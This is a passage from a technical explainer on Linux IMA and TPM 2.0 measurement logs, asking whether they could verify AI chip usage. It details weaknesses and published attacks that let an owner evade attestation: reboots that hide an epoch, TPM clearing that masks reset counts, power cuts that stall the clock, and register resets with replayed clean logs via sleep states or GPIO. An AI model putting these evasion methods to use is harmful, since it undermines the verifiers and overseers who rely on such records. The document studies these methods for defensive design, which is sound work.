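An official update of syslogd would also have added a second entry with a new digest to the list. To tell the attack from an update, a verifier needs the update's digest as a reference value, or a signature from someone it trusts. The test, which used a rootkit that made no attempt to evade IMA, shows that the method catches an intruder who replaces a program file. An intruder who takes over a running program through a flaw in it may never load a new file, and the list would then contain only the approved program.

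### Why the list does not count runs

Programs start so often that measuring them every time would slow the machine down. Sailer and colleagues timed the operations on a 2.4 GHz Pentium desktop, using a two-byte file so that the hashing itself took almost no time:

| What the kernel does when a file loads | Added time |
|---|---|
| Finds the file in its cache, unchanged | 0.08 microseconds |
| Hashes the file again and finds the digest in the list | 2.56 microseconds |
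| Hashes the file, adds an entry and extends the PCR | 5,430 microseconds |

The extend, which requires an exchange with the TPM, accounts for most of the last figure. Hashing also takes time for larger files, and a one-megabyte file took 12.7 milliseconds.

The kernel avoids most of this work by keeping a record of which files it has measured. If nobody has opened a file for writing since it was measured, the kernel loads it without hashing it again. More than 99.9% of calls ended this way. IMA therefore added about 5.5 milliseconds in total to a thousand runs of one small program, compared with about 5.4 seconds if the kernel had added an entry and extended the register on every run.

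The cache also kept the list short. Sailer and colleagues counted about 250 entries on a typical web server, and 500 to 600 on a desktop system after about a week. But the price of a short list is that each distinct file content appears in it only once. The 2004 rules gave these results:

| Event | Hash computed? | Entry added? |
|---|---|---|
| Program A runs for the first time | Yes | Yes |
| A runs again | No | No |
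| Someone opens A for writing, changes nothing, and A runs | Yes | No |
| A copy of A runs under another name | Yes | No |
| Version B replaces A and runs | Yes | Yes |
| A replaces B and runs again | Yes | No |

IMA logs a program only the first time it runs after a reboot, so the list shows that the program ran, but not how often or for how long. An owner could run a training program once for a permitted test, then run it again any number of times before the next reboot without adding another entry.

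The last row of the table shows a different problem. The verifier sees A followed by B and would wrongly think that B is still in use. Tushar Sugandhi described this problem in the kernel patch *IMA: support for duplicate measurement records*, where it applies to any recorded value that changes and then changes back.

Sugandhi added an option that turns off the search for duplicates. In a 2021 exchange with Sugandhi, a tester who created the same virtual storage device twice got a second entry only after turning this option on. Even with the option on, the list is not a count of program runs, because the kernel also marks each file it has measured and discards the mark when it removes the file's information from memory. Sassu explained in an earlier patch that the next access then leads to a new measurement. Sugandhi noted that such events can produce extra entries when duplicates are allowed.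 The number of extra entries would depend partly on how the kernel managed its memory, not only on how often the program ran.

The kernel now also searches for duplicates by the digest of the whole entry. If this digest covers the file's path, a copy of a program under a new name gets its own entry, which it did not in the 2004 version. This makes the list longer, but the list still does not show how many times a program ran.

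A usage log could not discard duplicates in this way. If two 45-unit jobs produced identical entries, the second would be dropped and the recorded total would be 45 instead of 90. Adding a sequence number or a running total would make every entry different. Each entry would then need its own extend operation, so the log's designer would have to decide how much computation each entry should cover.

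### What an extend costs today

Extends have not become much faster since 2004. On one machine in 2024, an ordinary extend took about 6 milliseconds, and one with added protection for the connection to the TPM took about 24. The IMA documentation says a reasonable policy adds about 5,000 entries at boot. At these speeds, the extends alone would take about 30 seconds without the protection and about two minutes with it.

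Linux can encrypt or authenticate messages between the kernel and the TPM, which may travel over exposed wires on the circuit board. The patch *tpm: Opt-in in disable PCR integrity protection* (Sakkinen, 2024) let owners turn this protection off when extending PCRs, because it slowed IMA down. The change went into Linux 6.12 (Phoronix, *Linux To Allow Disabling TPM PCR Integrity Protection Due To Performance Bottleneck*).

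This option is reasonable for an owner who trusts the people with access to the machine, but an owner who is under examination might tamper with the wires themselves. The setting is part of the kernel's command line, so a verifier could check it if the boot loader measures that command line.

A TPM that takes a few milliseconds per extend is far too slow to record each operation of an AI chip, but it would be more than fast enough to record periodic totals. At 6 milliseconds per extend, recording one total per minute would occupy the TPM for 0.01% of the time.

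### When a file changes after its measurement

A measurement is useful only if the machine then uses the same data. Linux prevents anyone from writing to a program file while a process has it loaded as executable code, but scripts and configuration files have no such protection. A process could use the gap as follows:

1. The shell asks the kernel to measure a script.
2. The kernel hashes the harmless script and extends the register.
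3. Another process writes different commands into the file.
4. The shell reads the file and runs the new commands.

Every entry in the list would be correct, and the list would match the register, but the list would not include the commands that ran. Engineers call this a time-of-measure, time-of-use race.

Sailer and colleagues made the kernel count how many processes had a measured file open. If a process asked to open the file for writing while the count was above zero, the kernel allowed it but deliberately invalidated the PCR by extending it with a random value, which it left out of the list and then deleted. After that, nobody could produce a list that matched the PCR, so every check failed until the machine rebooted.

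The kernel did the same if a process tried to write directly to the disk or to kernel memory, because such a write could change a program without opening its file. It also spoiled the register after an internal error, such as running out of memory for a new entry. In the team's experiments, ordinary use never triggered any of these responses.

Spoiling the register is a cautious choice when the owner wants to pass the check, but an owner who wants to fail it could spoil the register by opening a measured file for writing. Every entry since the last successful check would then be unverifiable, even those logged before the file was opened. The verifier would know that something had happened, but not whether it was deliberate. Frequent checks would limit the loss, because the verifier would already have confirmed the older entries.

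Today's kernel instead records a violation by writing an entry whose digest is all zeros and extending the register with a digest of all ones. When the verifier reaches the zeros, it substitutes the ones, so it can still check the rest of the list. According to the IMA documentation, it is up to the user to decide how far to trust the entries that follow.

For every violation, the kernel extends the register with the same value, all ones, whatever file is involved. The register therefore protects only the number and position of violation entries, not their descriptions. Someone who edits the list could replace the name of a sensitive configuration file with that of a harmless one, and the list would still match the register.

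*ima: limit both open-writers and ToMToU violations* (Zohar, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of violation. In an open-writers violation, a process opens a file for reading while another has it open for writing. In a time-of-measure, time-of-use (ToMToU) violation, a process opens a file for writing while another has it open for reading. The kernel used to log every occurrence of either, even if it had already recorded the same problem for that file.

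Zohar reduced this to one open-writers entry until all writers have closed the file, and one time-of-use entry until the next reader covered by the policy opens it. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, merged the change for Linux 6.15 as a performance improvement. As with the cache, the shorter list no longer gives a count, so one entry now means that at least one such event occurred.

### A list that keeps growing

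The list uses more kernel memory with every entry. In 2004, lists had well under a thousand entries. The IMA documentation now gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000, compared with about 50 for a boot log. A badly chosen policy can produce several hundred thousand, for example by measuring constantly changing activity logs.

In the documented format, an entry with a SHA-256 file hash and a forty-character path takes about 127 bytes, so a log of 100,000 entries would need roughly 13 megabytes, not counting the kernel's own overhead. That is a lot for a small device, though not for a large server.

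Sailer and colleagues recognized that an attacker could inflate the list by repeatedly changing and running program files, so they proposed a maximum length. Beyond it, the kernel would keep extending the register but stop storing entries, and the list would no longer match the register. This would save memory but lose all later evidence. A dishonest owner could reach the limit on purpose, much as they could spoil the register.

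*ima: Exporting and deleting IMA measurement records from kernel memory* (Sassu, 2026) proposes freeing the memory by letting a program save entries elsewhere and then delete them from the kernel. Deleting an entry does not change the register, which still depends on that entry's digest. If the program keeps every saved part in order and joins them to the current list, a verifier can check the combined list as if nothing had been deleted.

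The Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete* describes two methods for exporting and deleting the measurement list. In one, the kernel moves the whole list to a temporary area, a program reads and saves it, and the kernel deletes it after the program confirms. In the other, a program reads the list, works out how many entries are needed to match the latest quote, and tells the kernel to delete that many from the start of the list. Entries not yet covered by a quote stay in the kernel until the next check.

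The developers disagreed about how much of this work belonged in the kernel. In a December 2025 exchange with Sassu, Gregory Lumen argued that letting a program remove the first N entries was enough, and that a temporary area added needless complexity. The final version included both methods. Zohar (2026) submitted them on 18 June in the pull request *integrity: subsystem fixes for v7.2*, and the code was in the third test release of Linux 7.2, according to the kernel's change history.

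By default, the kernel does not allow log entries to be deleted. Zohar warned that deleting entries breaks remote checks unless someone has saved them safely, so the developers made deletion a build option. Even on kernels built with that option, only a process with administrator rights can delete entries.

The patch discussion also considered whether the verifier has to trust the program that saves the entries. *ima: Add support for staging measurements for deletion* stated that the verifier does not, because the TPM protects the list. A reviewer agreed that the TPM protects the list but had reservations about relying on such a program to reassemble it.

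The program can lose an entry, though it cannot forge one. If even one digest is missing, a new verifier cannot recompute the register from the start. An owner could therefore delete an embarrassing part of a usage log and blame a failed disk. A verifier that collects and stores the entries at every check would not depend on the owner's copy. If several verifiers check the same machine, each needs either the full list or a register value that it trusts from an earlier check. For this reason, the kernel documentation advises keeping all saved entries, even after one verifier has approved them.

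By default, deleting entries leaves their digests in kernel memory so that the kernel can still recognize duplicates. The owner can save more memory by removing the digests too, and the same entry may then appear in several saved parts of the log. These repeats show that the kernel measured a file again, but they are no more reliable as a count than those that Sugandhi's option allows.

### Starting a new kernel without resetting the TPM

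Linux can replace its own kernel without a full reboot by using kexec, which loads a new kernel into memory and jumps to it directly. This saves time because the firmware does not have to start the hardware again. It also does not reset the TPM, so PCR 10 keeps its value while the memory holding the old list passes to the new kernel.

When kexec starts a new kernel, the old kernel has to pass its list of IMA measurements to the new one. If the new kernel started with an empty list, its first entries would extend a register that already depended on thousands of earlier entries, and a verifier who began from zero could never reach the right value. Linux added support for this transfer in stages. Version 6.0, for example, added it for x86 machines, which include most PCs and servers.

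In the past, the handover could lose log entries. An administrator first loads the new kernel and later, perhaps much later, tells the machine to switch to it. Linux copied the list at the first step. If the list had 5,000 entries at that point and the old kernel measured 20 more files before the switch, the register covered 5,020 entries but the new kernel received only 5,000. Every later check of the list against the register failed, although nobody had tampered with anything.

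Earlier attempts to fix this did not make it into the kernel, as Sugandhi noted when proposing another. Torvalds merged a later version for Linux 6.16. The running kernel still reserves memory for the list when it loads the new kernel, but it now copies the entries only when it switches to the new kernel. By then it has stopped sending commands to the TPM, so no further extend can make the register differ from the copied list.

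The reserved memory can still be too small, because the kernel must fix its size before it knows how many entries will follow. By default, the kernel adds half a memory page (two kilobytes on most PCs), which is enough for about 16 more entries at 127 bytes each. The owner can raise this extra space when building the kernel, but only to 40 kilobytes, or about 320 entries. A busy machine that waits several days between the two steps could exceed either limit.

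*ima: measure kexec load and exec events as critical data* (Chen, 2025) added an entry at each of the two steps to make such losses easier to diagnose. Each entry gives the size of the reserved memory, the size of the list and the number of entries at that moment. Someone investigating a failed check can compare these numbers to see whether the list had outgrown its space, but can't use them to recover the missing digests.

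Entries could also be lost during export if kexec happened after a program had moved the list to the temporary area but before it had confirmed deletion. The kernel handles this by placing the waiting entries before the current ones and passing both to the new kernel. The program's request to delete the waiting entries then fails, which signals that the new kernel will have them and the program should not save them again. The kernel does not carry over the count of all entries, including deleted ones, so, as Sassu pointed out, the number in the next kexec entry counts from the previous kexec, not from boot.

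After kexec, the new kernel takes over measuring programs, so the verifier needs evidence of which kernel it is. The firmware cannot provide this because it does not run during kexec. The old kernel can measure the new one before the switch, but according to the IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax*, this requires its own rules in the policy. Without them, an approved kernel could switch to one that records nothing, and the measurement list would look as if the machine had simply run no new programs.

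AI chips could face the same problem if their firmware restarts or is updated while a usage register keeps its value. The old firmware would have to save every log entry before it stopped, record which firmware came next, and leave no time when the chip could compute without a measuring agent. If the chip cleared the register instead, the new log would be easy to check on its own, but the verifier would need another way to connect it to the old one.

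## Restarts: what a signed report shows about earlier sessions

An ordinary reboot, unlike kexec, resets the boot PCRs to their starting values and clears the event log from memory. This suits measured boot, because the verifier wants to know what the machine is running now, and the new log is short and covers only the current epoch. A log of AI chip use would have to cover months or years, so it matters what a signed report can show about earlier epochs.

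### How a reboot can hide a bad epoch

Sailer and colleagues described a server that passes two checks and misbehaves between them. With invented times and an invented attack, their example runs as follows:

1. At 12:00, a customer checks the server and finds only approved software.
2. At 12:01, an intruder starts a program that copies card numbers. The kernel measures it and adds it to the list.
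3. At 12:02, the customer sends an order and the server processes it.
4. At 12:03, the intruder reboots the server, which loads the approved software in the same order as before.
5. At 12:06, the customer checks again and finds the same list as at 12:00.

Both quotes are genuine, both nonces are fresh, and both lists match their registers. The kernel recorded the malicious program, but that record lasted only two minutes. Sailer and colleagues note that such a reboot can be very fast.

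The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), revision 1.59 of the TPM 2.0 specification, gives the same sequence of events as a reason for TPMs to count their resets.

### A counter in each epoch's log

Sailer and colleagues proposed a remedy that depends on four premises:

1. The TPM has a monotonic counter, a stored number that can rise but never fall and that survives loss of power.
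2. The firmware raises this counter at every boot.
3. The kernel adds the counter's value to the measurement list and extends the PCR with it.
4. Each list matches the quote that came with it.

Suppose the counter is at 7 in the first list. If the server reboots into the approved firmware and kernel, the new list will have 8 or more in the same position, so it cannot begin with the old list. If the first list is a prefix of the second, the server has not rebooted, and the prefix test is sound again. The intruder must therefore either leave the malicious program on the list or reboot, which changes the counter.

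The verifier has to trust the firmware to raise the counter and the kernel to record it, but only in the epochs it checks. During the hidden epoch, the intruder could run altered firmware that leaves the counter at 7. To pass the second check, however, the server must boot the approved firmware again, which raises the counter to 8. The counter would also read 8 if the server had booted altered firmware ten times before that, so the verifier would know that the server had rebooted but not how many times.

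The firmware also has to disable the TPM if the counter reaches its maximum. Rebooting is unlikely to cause this, because the TPM specification of the time required counters to withstand an increment every five seconds for seven years, or about 44 million increments.

A power cut or a routine update makes a log fail the prefix test, just as a cover-up does. A web shop's customer can respond by treating the transaction as unverified. But the owner of an AI cluster will reboot machines for maintenance, so two checks a month apart would often fall in different epochs, and an honest owner would fail the test as often as a dishonest one.

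### The reset counters in a TPM 2.0 quote

In TPM 2.0, the TPM counts its own resets, so the verifier no longer depends on the firmware to count them. Every quote includes two counters, resetCount and restartCount, along with a clock reading and a flag that shows whether the reading is safe to rely on. The TPM signs all four together with the PCR digest. The Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026) corrects other parts of revision 1.59 but lists no change to these fields.

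| Event | Boot PCRs | resetCount | restartCount |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM Reset, as in an ordinary boot | Return to starting values | Rises by 1 | Returns to 0 |
| TPM Restart, as after hibernation | Return to starting values | Unchanged | Rises by 1 |
| TPM Resume, as after sleep | Keep their saved values | Unchanged | Rises by 1 |
| Dynamic launch | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises by 1 |

In a dynamic launch, the processor starts a new chain of measurements on a running machine. This clears PCR 17, and on some platforms other registers, but does not change the boot PCRs.

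A verifier needs to compare both resetCount and restartCount, because a TPM Restart clears the boot PCRs without changing resetCount. A boot counts as a Restart rather than a Reset if software sent a shutdown command telling the TPM to save its state and the next startup is an ordinary one. An owner could send that command before rebooting, and a verifier who checked only resetCount would not detect that the boot PCRs had been cleared.

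If both counters are unchanged between two quotes and nobody has cleared the TPM, the boot PCRs have not gone back to their starting values. The verifier can then use the prefix test without a counter in the log.

The TPM provides these numbers but does not act on them. Ken Goldman, one of the specification's editors, noted in a discussion of attackers who reset the TPM that resetCount can detect such an attack but not protect against it. Bottomley (2018), in *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security*, replied that software would have to check resetCount as an additional step. He preferred to derive the keys for messages between the kernel and the TPM from a random seed that the TPM replaces at each reset, because communication then fails immediately after a reset.

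### Two resets between Monday and Tuesday

Suppose a verifier requests a quote at noon on Monday and another at noon on Tuesday. Monday's quote has resetCount 41 and Tuesday's has 43. Both signatures are valid, and each log matches its PCRs.

The verifier learns that the TPM reset twice during those 24 hours. Tuesday's log starts at the second reset and covers only epoch 43. Epoch 42 began and ended between the quotes, so neither quote contains a PCR value from it. The verifier also has no evidence about the rest of epoch 41, from Monday noon to the first reset, because that reset returned the PCRs to their starting values.

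Epoch 42 could have lasted a minute, if both resets were part of a firmware update, or 23 hours, while the machine trained a model. The quotes would be the same in both cases. There may also have been more than one hidden epoch, since a TPM Restart between the two resets would have cleared the PCRs again, and the next reset would have returned restartCount to zero.

### Why the clock does not fill the gap

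The TPM's clock counts milliseconds while the TPM has power. Software with the owner's authorization can set the clock forward, and the Trusted Computing Group expects software to do this after each startup to make up for the time without power. If the clock moved forward by 24 hours between the two quotes, the machine could have been either on or off all night.

The clock's rate is also approximate. The specification requires the clock to run within 15% of real time but lets software adjust its rate, so in the worst case someone with the owner's authorization could make it run about 32% fast or slow.

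A sudden loss of power can set the TPM's clock back, although software cannot. To limit wear on its non-volatile memory, the TPM saves the clock only at intervals of up to 2^22 milliseconds (about 70 minutes). If the power fails without a shutdown command, the clock restarts from the last saved value. Suppose the TPM saves a reading of 10:00 and loses power at 10:50. When it restarts, its clock reads 10:00 and repeats the next 50 minutes. The TPM therefore marks the clock as unsafe until the next save, at 11:10. In an orderly shutdown, the TPM saves the exact reading, so the clock stays safe.

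An owner could use this to keep the TPM's clock from advancing much. On a TPM that saves every 70 minutes, the owner could run the machine for an hour, cut the power and start again. After twenty such sessions, the clock would be almost where it began. The specification describes this trick as a way to keep a time-limited key from expiring. A verifier who also checks resetCount would still detect the sessions, because the count would rise by 20.

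### Keys that obscure the counters

A quote shows the true counts only if its signing key belongs to the platform or endorsement hierarchy, two of the groups into which a TPM sorts its keys. For any other key, the TPM adds a number specific to that key to resetCount, restartCount and the firmware version before signing. This prevents someone who sees quotes from two keys from using these values to work out that both belong to the same machine.

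The added number stays the same for the life of the key, so the verifier can still calculate the number of resets between two quotes. In the example, the quotes might show 900,041 and 900,043 instead of 41 and 43, but the difference would still be two resets. If the owner switched keys between the quotes, the difference would be meaningless, and the verifier would have to treat the new key as the start of a new record, with an unknown gap before it.

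The owner can also clear the TPM, an operation intended for a change of ownership. Clearing sets both resetCount and the clock to zero and makes the keys in the owner's hierarchy permanently unusable. If the same key from that hierarchy signs both quotes, the verifier can therefore conclude that nobody cleared the TPM between them.

Endorsement keys do not provide this assurance, because the TPM derives them from a seed that survives clearing and can create the same primary key again. The specification's rules therefore seem to let an owner hide resets. Suppose that after Monday's quote, the owner clears the TPM, resets it 43 times and moves the clock forward to a plausible time. Tuesday's quote then shows a reset count of 43, signed by the same endorsement-hierarchy key, and the verifier counts two resets instead of more than 40. To prevent this, the verifier could also require a signature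 from an owner key that it had seen before.

### Storage that outlasts a restart

A TPM also has non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. Software can reserve part of this memory as an index and choose its type. A counter index holds a 64-bit number that software can only increase. An extend index holds a hash that software can change only by extending it, as with a PCR.

The TPM can keep the working value of an index in RAM to reduce wear. The specification calls this a hybrid index. What happens at a reset depends on where the value is:

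| Storage | Value after a TPM Reset |
|---|---|
| PCR | Returns to its starting value |
| Counter index, ordinary | Unchanged |
| Counter index, hybrid | Unchanged after an orderly shutdown, otherwise may jump ahead |
| Extend index, ordinary | Unchanged |
| Extend index, hybrid | Starts again from zero at the next extend |

An ordinary extend index could therefore protect a single log across many restarts. If the measuring agent extended the index with entries in epochs 41, 42 and 43, its value on Tuesday would depend on all of them. If the owner left the entries from epoch 42 out of the log, the log would no longer match that value.

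Someone might get around this protection by deleting an index. If they delete a counter and create it again under the same name, its first value will be higher than any that a counter with that name has ever had on that TPM. An extend index, however, starts again from zero. Clearing the TPM also removes every index created with the owner's authorization. The manufacturer's firmware can prevent deletion by creating an index with a deletion rule that nobody can satisfy.

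Non-volatile memory also wears out. SEALSQ's *QVaultTPM 185 Datasheet* gives an endurance of 200,000 write and erase cycles for a recent TPM. If each extend used one cycle of the same memory cells, an agent that recorded a total every minute would reach the limit in 139 days, and one that recorded a total every hour would reach it in almost 23 years. A PCR can easily handle one total a minute, so the limit on how often totals can be recorded is stricter for a log that must survive restarts.

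A hybrid counter avoids most of this wear. One that saves its value every 4,096 increments could count once a second for about 26 years within 200,000 cycles. After a power cut, the TPM has no record of how far the counter had risen in RAM, so it restarts the counter at the highest value it could have reached before the next save. In the specification's example, written here in decimal, the saved value is 95,137 and the counter restarts at 98,303. If each increment stood for a unit of computation, the total might be up to 3,166 units too high but never too low. A verifier worried about hidden use would prefer an error in that direction, though the owner could dispute the excess.

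A hybrid extend index loses its chain at a reset, so it offers no similar compromise. A measuring agent could instead extend a PCR every minute and copy the PCR's value into an ordinary extend index every hour. A power cut would then leave at most an hour of entries without a register to protect them. But an owner could repeatedly cut the power just before the hourly copy, so the verifier would need resetCount to see how often this happened.

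### systemd's extra registers

systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, has recently put extend indices to wide use. Poettering (2024), who leads its development, explained at a Linux conference that other software had already claimed all the available PCRs. His solution was to use extend indices as "fake" PCRs, which systemd calls NvPCRs. Posting as pid_eins (2026), he wrote that they had arrived in version 259 and that version 260 would add one to record the disk images that make up the operating system.

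The values in these registers do not survive a reset, although "Nv" stands for non-volatile. The systemd documentation describes them as "no less volatile than classic PCRs". By default, systemd uses hybrid indices, which stay in RAM. The exception is a register called "hardware", which records the machine's product identifier once per boot. systemd keeps this one in non-volatile memory because the TPM's RAM is so limited and one write per boot causes little wear. The documentation's statement about volatility makes no exception for it.

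Another register, "login", gets an entry the first time each user logs in after a boot. In systemd's description, the result is an append-only record of the users active during the current boot. It doesn't show who logged in before the last reboot. The designers wanted more room for PCR-like measurements and weren't trying to keep a history across restarts.

They did have to solve the deletion problem, since anyone with access to the TPM could delete one of these indices and create it again with a value of zero. Their solution has two parts:

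- The first write to a new index requires an authorization that is available only during an early stage of startup. Later writes need none. If someone recreates the index while the system is running, they cannot make that first write.
- During startup, systemd extends PCR 9 with a hash of the index's attributes, including its write rule. If someone recreates the index with a weaker rule, its hash no longer matches the one in PCR 9.

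A persistent usage register would need similar protection, but PCR 9 would not be enough, because the owner could recreate the index with a weaker rule and then reboot, which would clear PCR 9. The verifier would have to keep its own record of the expected attributes.

Storage space is also limited. Poettering, posting as pid_eins, described index space as very scarce, and if it runs out, systemd skips the least important registers and continues. That is sensible for an optional security measurement, but a chip that skipped its usage register and kept computing would leave a gap in the record.

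### Finding a missing epoch and recovering its contents

A missing epoch may have contained no work, because resetCount rises by one whether a machine shuts down right after booting or runs all night. The TPM's command audit, an optional record of selected TPM commands, has a counter that rises only when the TPM records the first command in a new audit log. If the verifier has logs 5 and 7, log 6 must have contained at least one entry, so the owner can't dismiss it as empty. The Trusted Computing Group chose this rule so that any missing log would be suspect. A usage counter could likewise rise at the first computation after a restart instead of at power-on.

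To recover what happened in epoch 42, the verifier needs a saved copy of its log and a trustworthy hash value to check it against. The machine could get the hash value by requesting a quote just before it shuts down, and store the quote with the log. The quote would include resetCount 42, so the owner could not pass it off as a quote from another epoch. But it would cover only the entries made before the TPM signed it, so a dishonest owner could save the quote, run an unapproved program for ten hours and then reboot.

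A persistent extend index removes that choice if the measuring agent extends it before each program starts. Starting the unapproved program then changes the index, and the change remains after the reboot. On Tuesday, the TPM can sign the index's current value, and a log that omits the program will not match the signed value. This works only if the agent was running. If the owner had started a kernel without the agent in epoch 42, the index would not have changed, and resetCount would be the only sign that the epoch had existed.

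The owner might also delete the log. The index would still show that entries were missing, and the counters would show how many resets had occurred, but neither would reveal what the missing entries contained. A verifier that needed a figure for that period would have to estimate it, for example by assuming that the chip had run at full capacity the whole time between the two quotes.

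## Attacks that clear the registers and replay a clean log

An owner who reboots to hide an epoch in which unapproved software ran has to return to approved software before the next check. This holds only if the TPM never resets without the rest of the machine. If the TPM resets alone, its registers are cleared while the same software keeps running. That software can then extend the registers with the digests from a clean log, and the TPM will produce a valid signature over values that match the false log.

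In the toy register, suppose the entry 45 stands for a forbidden program. The true history of 120, 45 and 300 gives 6938. After a reset of the register alone, the software extends only 120 and 300. The register then holds 4020, which matches a log with those two entries, even though the forbidden program may still be running. The quote includes the verifier's fresh nonce, and the forger has not broken a hash function or stolen a key.

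The owner of a computer needs the digests of approved software to forge its boot log. A usage log would have no reference values to match, so the owner of an AI chip could reset only the registers and then make up any plausible series of usage figures.

### Kauer's three conditions

Kauer (2007), in *OSLO*, set out three conditions for trusting a chain of hashes:

1. The first code that runs after a reset is trustworthy, and nobody can replace it.
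2. Nobody can reset the PCRs without passing control to trusted code.
3. The chain is unbroken, so no code runs unless earlier code has hashed it.

He then showed that the systems of the time broke all three.

The first condition failed on an HP business notebook. The notebook stored its first measuring code in rewritable memory, and its update procedure did not check for a manufacturer's signature. Kauer changed one bit in the firmware's TPM driver, which stopped the firmware from sending commands to the TPM. After the notebook booted, the PCRs still held their starting values, so later software could have recorded any measurements in them. The remedy is for firmware to accept only signed updates, as the Trusted Computing Group's rules already required.

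For the second condition, Kauer had found in 2004 that one TPM 1.1 chip had a maintenance feature that let software reset it while the rest of the machine kept running. Other chips lacked this feature, but he could reset them through the reset line on the circuit board, and he presumed that the same would work on any TPM. He acknowledged that the Trusted Computing Group did not claim to protect against hardware attacks, but pointed out that some uses of the TPM, such as digital rights management, treat the device's owner as untrusted, as an examiner would treat the owner of an AI chip.

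All three publicly available boot loaders with TPM support broke the third condition. One hashed the Linux kernel but not the setup code that ran before it. Another read each file twice, once to load it and once to hash it, so someone who controlled the disk or network could supply different data the second time. The last failed to extend a PCR with its own code when it started from a hard disk.

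Kauer's answer was the dynamic launch, in which a special processor instruction resets PCR 17 to zero, extends it with the hash of a small loader and starts that loader. An ordinary TPM reset sets PCR 17 to all ones instead, so software that resets the TPM can't recreate the value that a dynamic launch would produce. Kauer's loader, OSLO, had 1,534 lines of source code, compared with 19,600 for the GRUB boot loader. It removed the boot loader and most of the firmware from the chain of trust, but not the firmware's system management code, which keeps running underneath the operating system.

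### Waking from sleep with nothing to restore

Han and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the operating system and boot loader can break the second condition, even one who cannot install altered firmware or reach the circuit board.

When a PC goes into deep sleep, it cuts the power to the TPM. The operating system should first tell the TPM to save its state, and the firmware should tell the TPM to restore that state when the machine wakes. But the operating system is one of the things the registers are meant to record. An altered kernel can skip the save request, which leaves the TPM with no saved state to restore when the machine wakes.

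In this case, a TPM 1.2 goes into failure mode and stays unavailable until the machine resets, while a TPM 2.0 returns an error and waits for another startup command. The firmware was then supposed to take "corrective action," which the TPM 2.0 specification did not clearly define. If the firmware ignored the error and woke the operating system, the altered kernel could start the TPM with empty registers.

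Han and colleagues tested eleven configurations on nine models of PC and mainboard, two of which they tried with both TPM generations:

| Model | With TPM 2.0 | With TPM 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel NUC5i5MYHE | Reset | – |
| Intel Compute Stick | Reset | – |
| ASUS Q170M-C | Reset | – |
| GIGABYTE Q170M-MK | Reset, but replayed values did not match | – |
| GIGABYTE H170-D3HP | Reset | Failure mode |
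| Dell Optiplex 7040 | Reset | Kept its registers |
| Lenovo X1 Carbon | – | Failure mode |
| Lenovo ThinkCentre m93p | – | Failure mode |
| HP z840 | – | Failure mode |

All six TPM 2.0 configurations allowed the reset, and none of the five with TPM 1.2 did. The Dell kept its registers with TPM 1.2, apparently because it neither cut the TPM's power nor tried to restore its state. The same Dell firmware version allowed the reset with TPM 2.0, so it must have contained separate instructions for the two TPM generations.

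On most of the machines, the value in PCR 4 began with 1C2549F2 after a normal boot and with DF5AD048 after a boot with the altered boot loader. After the reset and replay, it began with 1C2549F2 again, although the altered software was still running. The replay failed on the GIGABYTE Q170M-MK only because its firmware had logged two entries that it never extended into a PCR. An attacker who left those two entries out of the replay should get the right values.

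The team also attacked tboot, an open-source program that uses Intel's version of the dynamic launch. When a machine wakes from sleep, the processor resets the dynamic PCRs and measures tboot again. This measurement covered tboot's instructions and read-only data, but not its writable data, which included pointers to the functions that send commands to the TPM. An attacker who changed those pointers could make unmeasured code run during the launch and extend false digests into the PCRs. This broke Kauer's third condition, even though tboot used the dynamic launch, which he had recommended.

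The tboot attack worked on four configurations, two of which used TPM 1.2 and had resisted the sleep attack. Han and colleagues wrote a patch that took the pointers out of writable memory, and the tboot project adopted it.

### Failing closed

A component fails closed if it stops working when it cannot confirm that its state is sound. TPM 1.2 did this on four of the five configurations. The verifier could not get a quote from such a machine, so it had a missing record instead of a false one. However, an innocent bug in the operating system's sleep code has the same effect, and the machine then cannot provide a quote until it reboots. For most servers, this is a minor drawback.

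Han and colleagues proposed that the TPM 2.0 specification also require a TPM to enter failure mode when it has no state to restore. This would need new TPM firmware. As a stopgap, owners could turn off deep sleep where their machines allowed it. The flaw is listed as CVE-2018-6622. When the study appeared in August 2018, Intel and Dell were preparing corrected firmware for their machines.

Under the TPM 2.0 rules, the TPM detected the problem but left the response to firmware written by another company. Intel, Dell, GIGABYTE and ASUS failed to handle it on the machines tested. Only a few chip makers have to implement a rule correctly if the register enforces it, but every maker of computers and mainboards has to if the firmware does.

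Firmware could still fail closed without a change to the TPM by starting it with empty registers and extending the error separator into PCRs 0 to 7 before waking the operating system. Those registers would then be unable to reach the values of a normal boot.

Failure mode fixes the sleep flaw, but it only helps when the TPM receives a request to restore saved state it does not have. It does not stop attacks on the reset line. If someone resets the TPM through that line and sends an ordinary startup command, the TPM cannot distinguish this from the machine being switched on. Kauer restarted his chips this way.

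A TPM in failure mode also does not stop the computer, so Han and colleagues' machines could have kept running any program with no working register to record it. A usage log that failed closed in the same way would protect the record from forgery, but to prevent unrecorded work, the AI chip would also have to stop computing.

### A reset line that software can drive

*TPM GPIO fail* (2024) showed that software can reset a discrete TPM on PCs with Intel processors, without physical access to the reset line. On these PCs, the TPM receives its reset signal from the chipset, a companion chip that connects the processor to other devices. Many of the chipset's pins have more than one function, and software can choose between them. The operating system could therefore take control of the reset pin and clear the TPM's PCRs while the machine kept running. Someone who had broken into the machine over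 a network could do the same.

Intel's chipsets have a lock for the pin settings, and firmware can turn it on before any other software starts. The author had not found a single device on the market that used the lock correctly, but did not report how many they had examined. The open-source firmware project coreboot had code for the lock, but the code did not work on platforms older than Meteor Lake, a generation of Intel processors from 2023.

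The author reported the problem to Intel in February 2024. Intel replied that its confidential guide for firmware writers already covered the lock, so the fault was in other companies' firmware. It first named only MSI, a manufacturer the author had never mentioned, and later referred to unspecified partners. Intel did not assign the problem a public identifier, which makes it harder for a verifier to look up which machines are affected.

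A variant of the attack applies to Intel's Boot Guard in its measurement-only mode, which records the firmware's digest and then lets any firmware start. Malicious firmware would get control before the lock was set, so it could reset the TPM and replace its own digest with that of the genuine firmware. The author suggested that a component that runs earlier set the lock. Intel declined, because an attacker would need physical access to install the malicious firmware, and someone with that access could tamper with a discrete TPM anyway.

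The author answered that someone who leaves a laptop in a hotel room wants to detect rewritten firmware, which leaves no visible trace, whereas extra hardware wired to the TPM would be hard to hide. This argument applies to AI clusters too, if inspectors visit and look for added hardware. But a cluster's owner has constant physical access, so a lock set by the firmware protects the record only if the owner can't replace that firmware.

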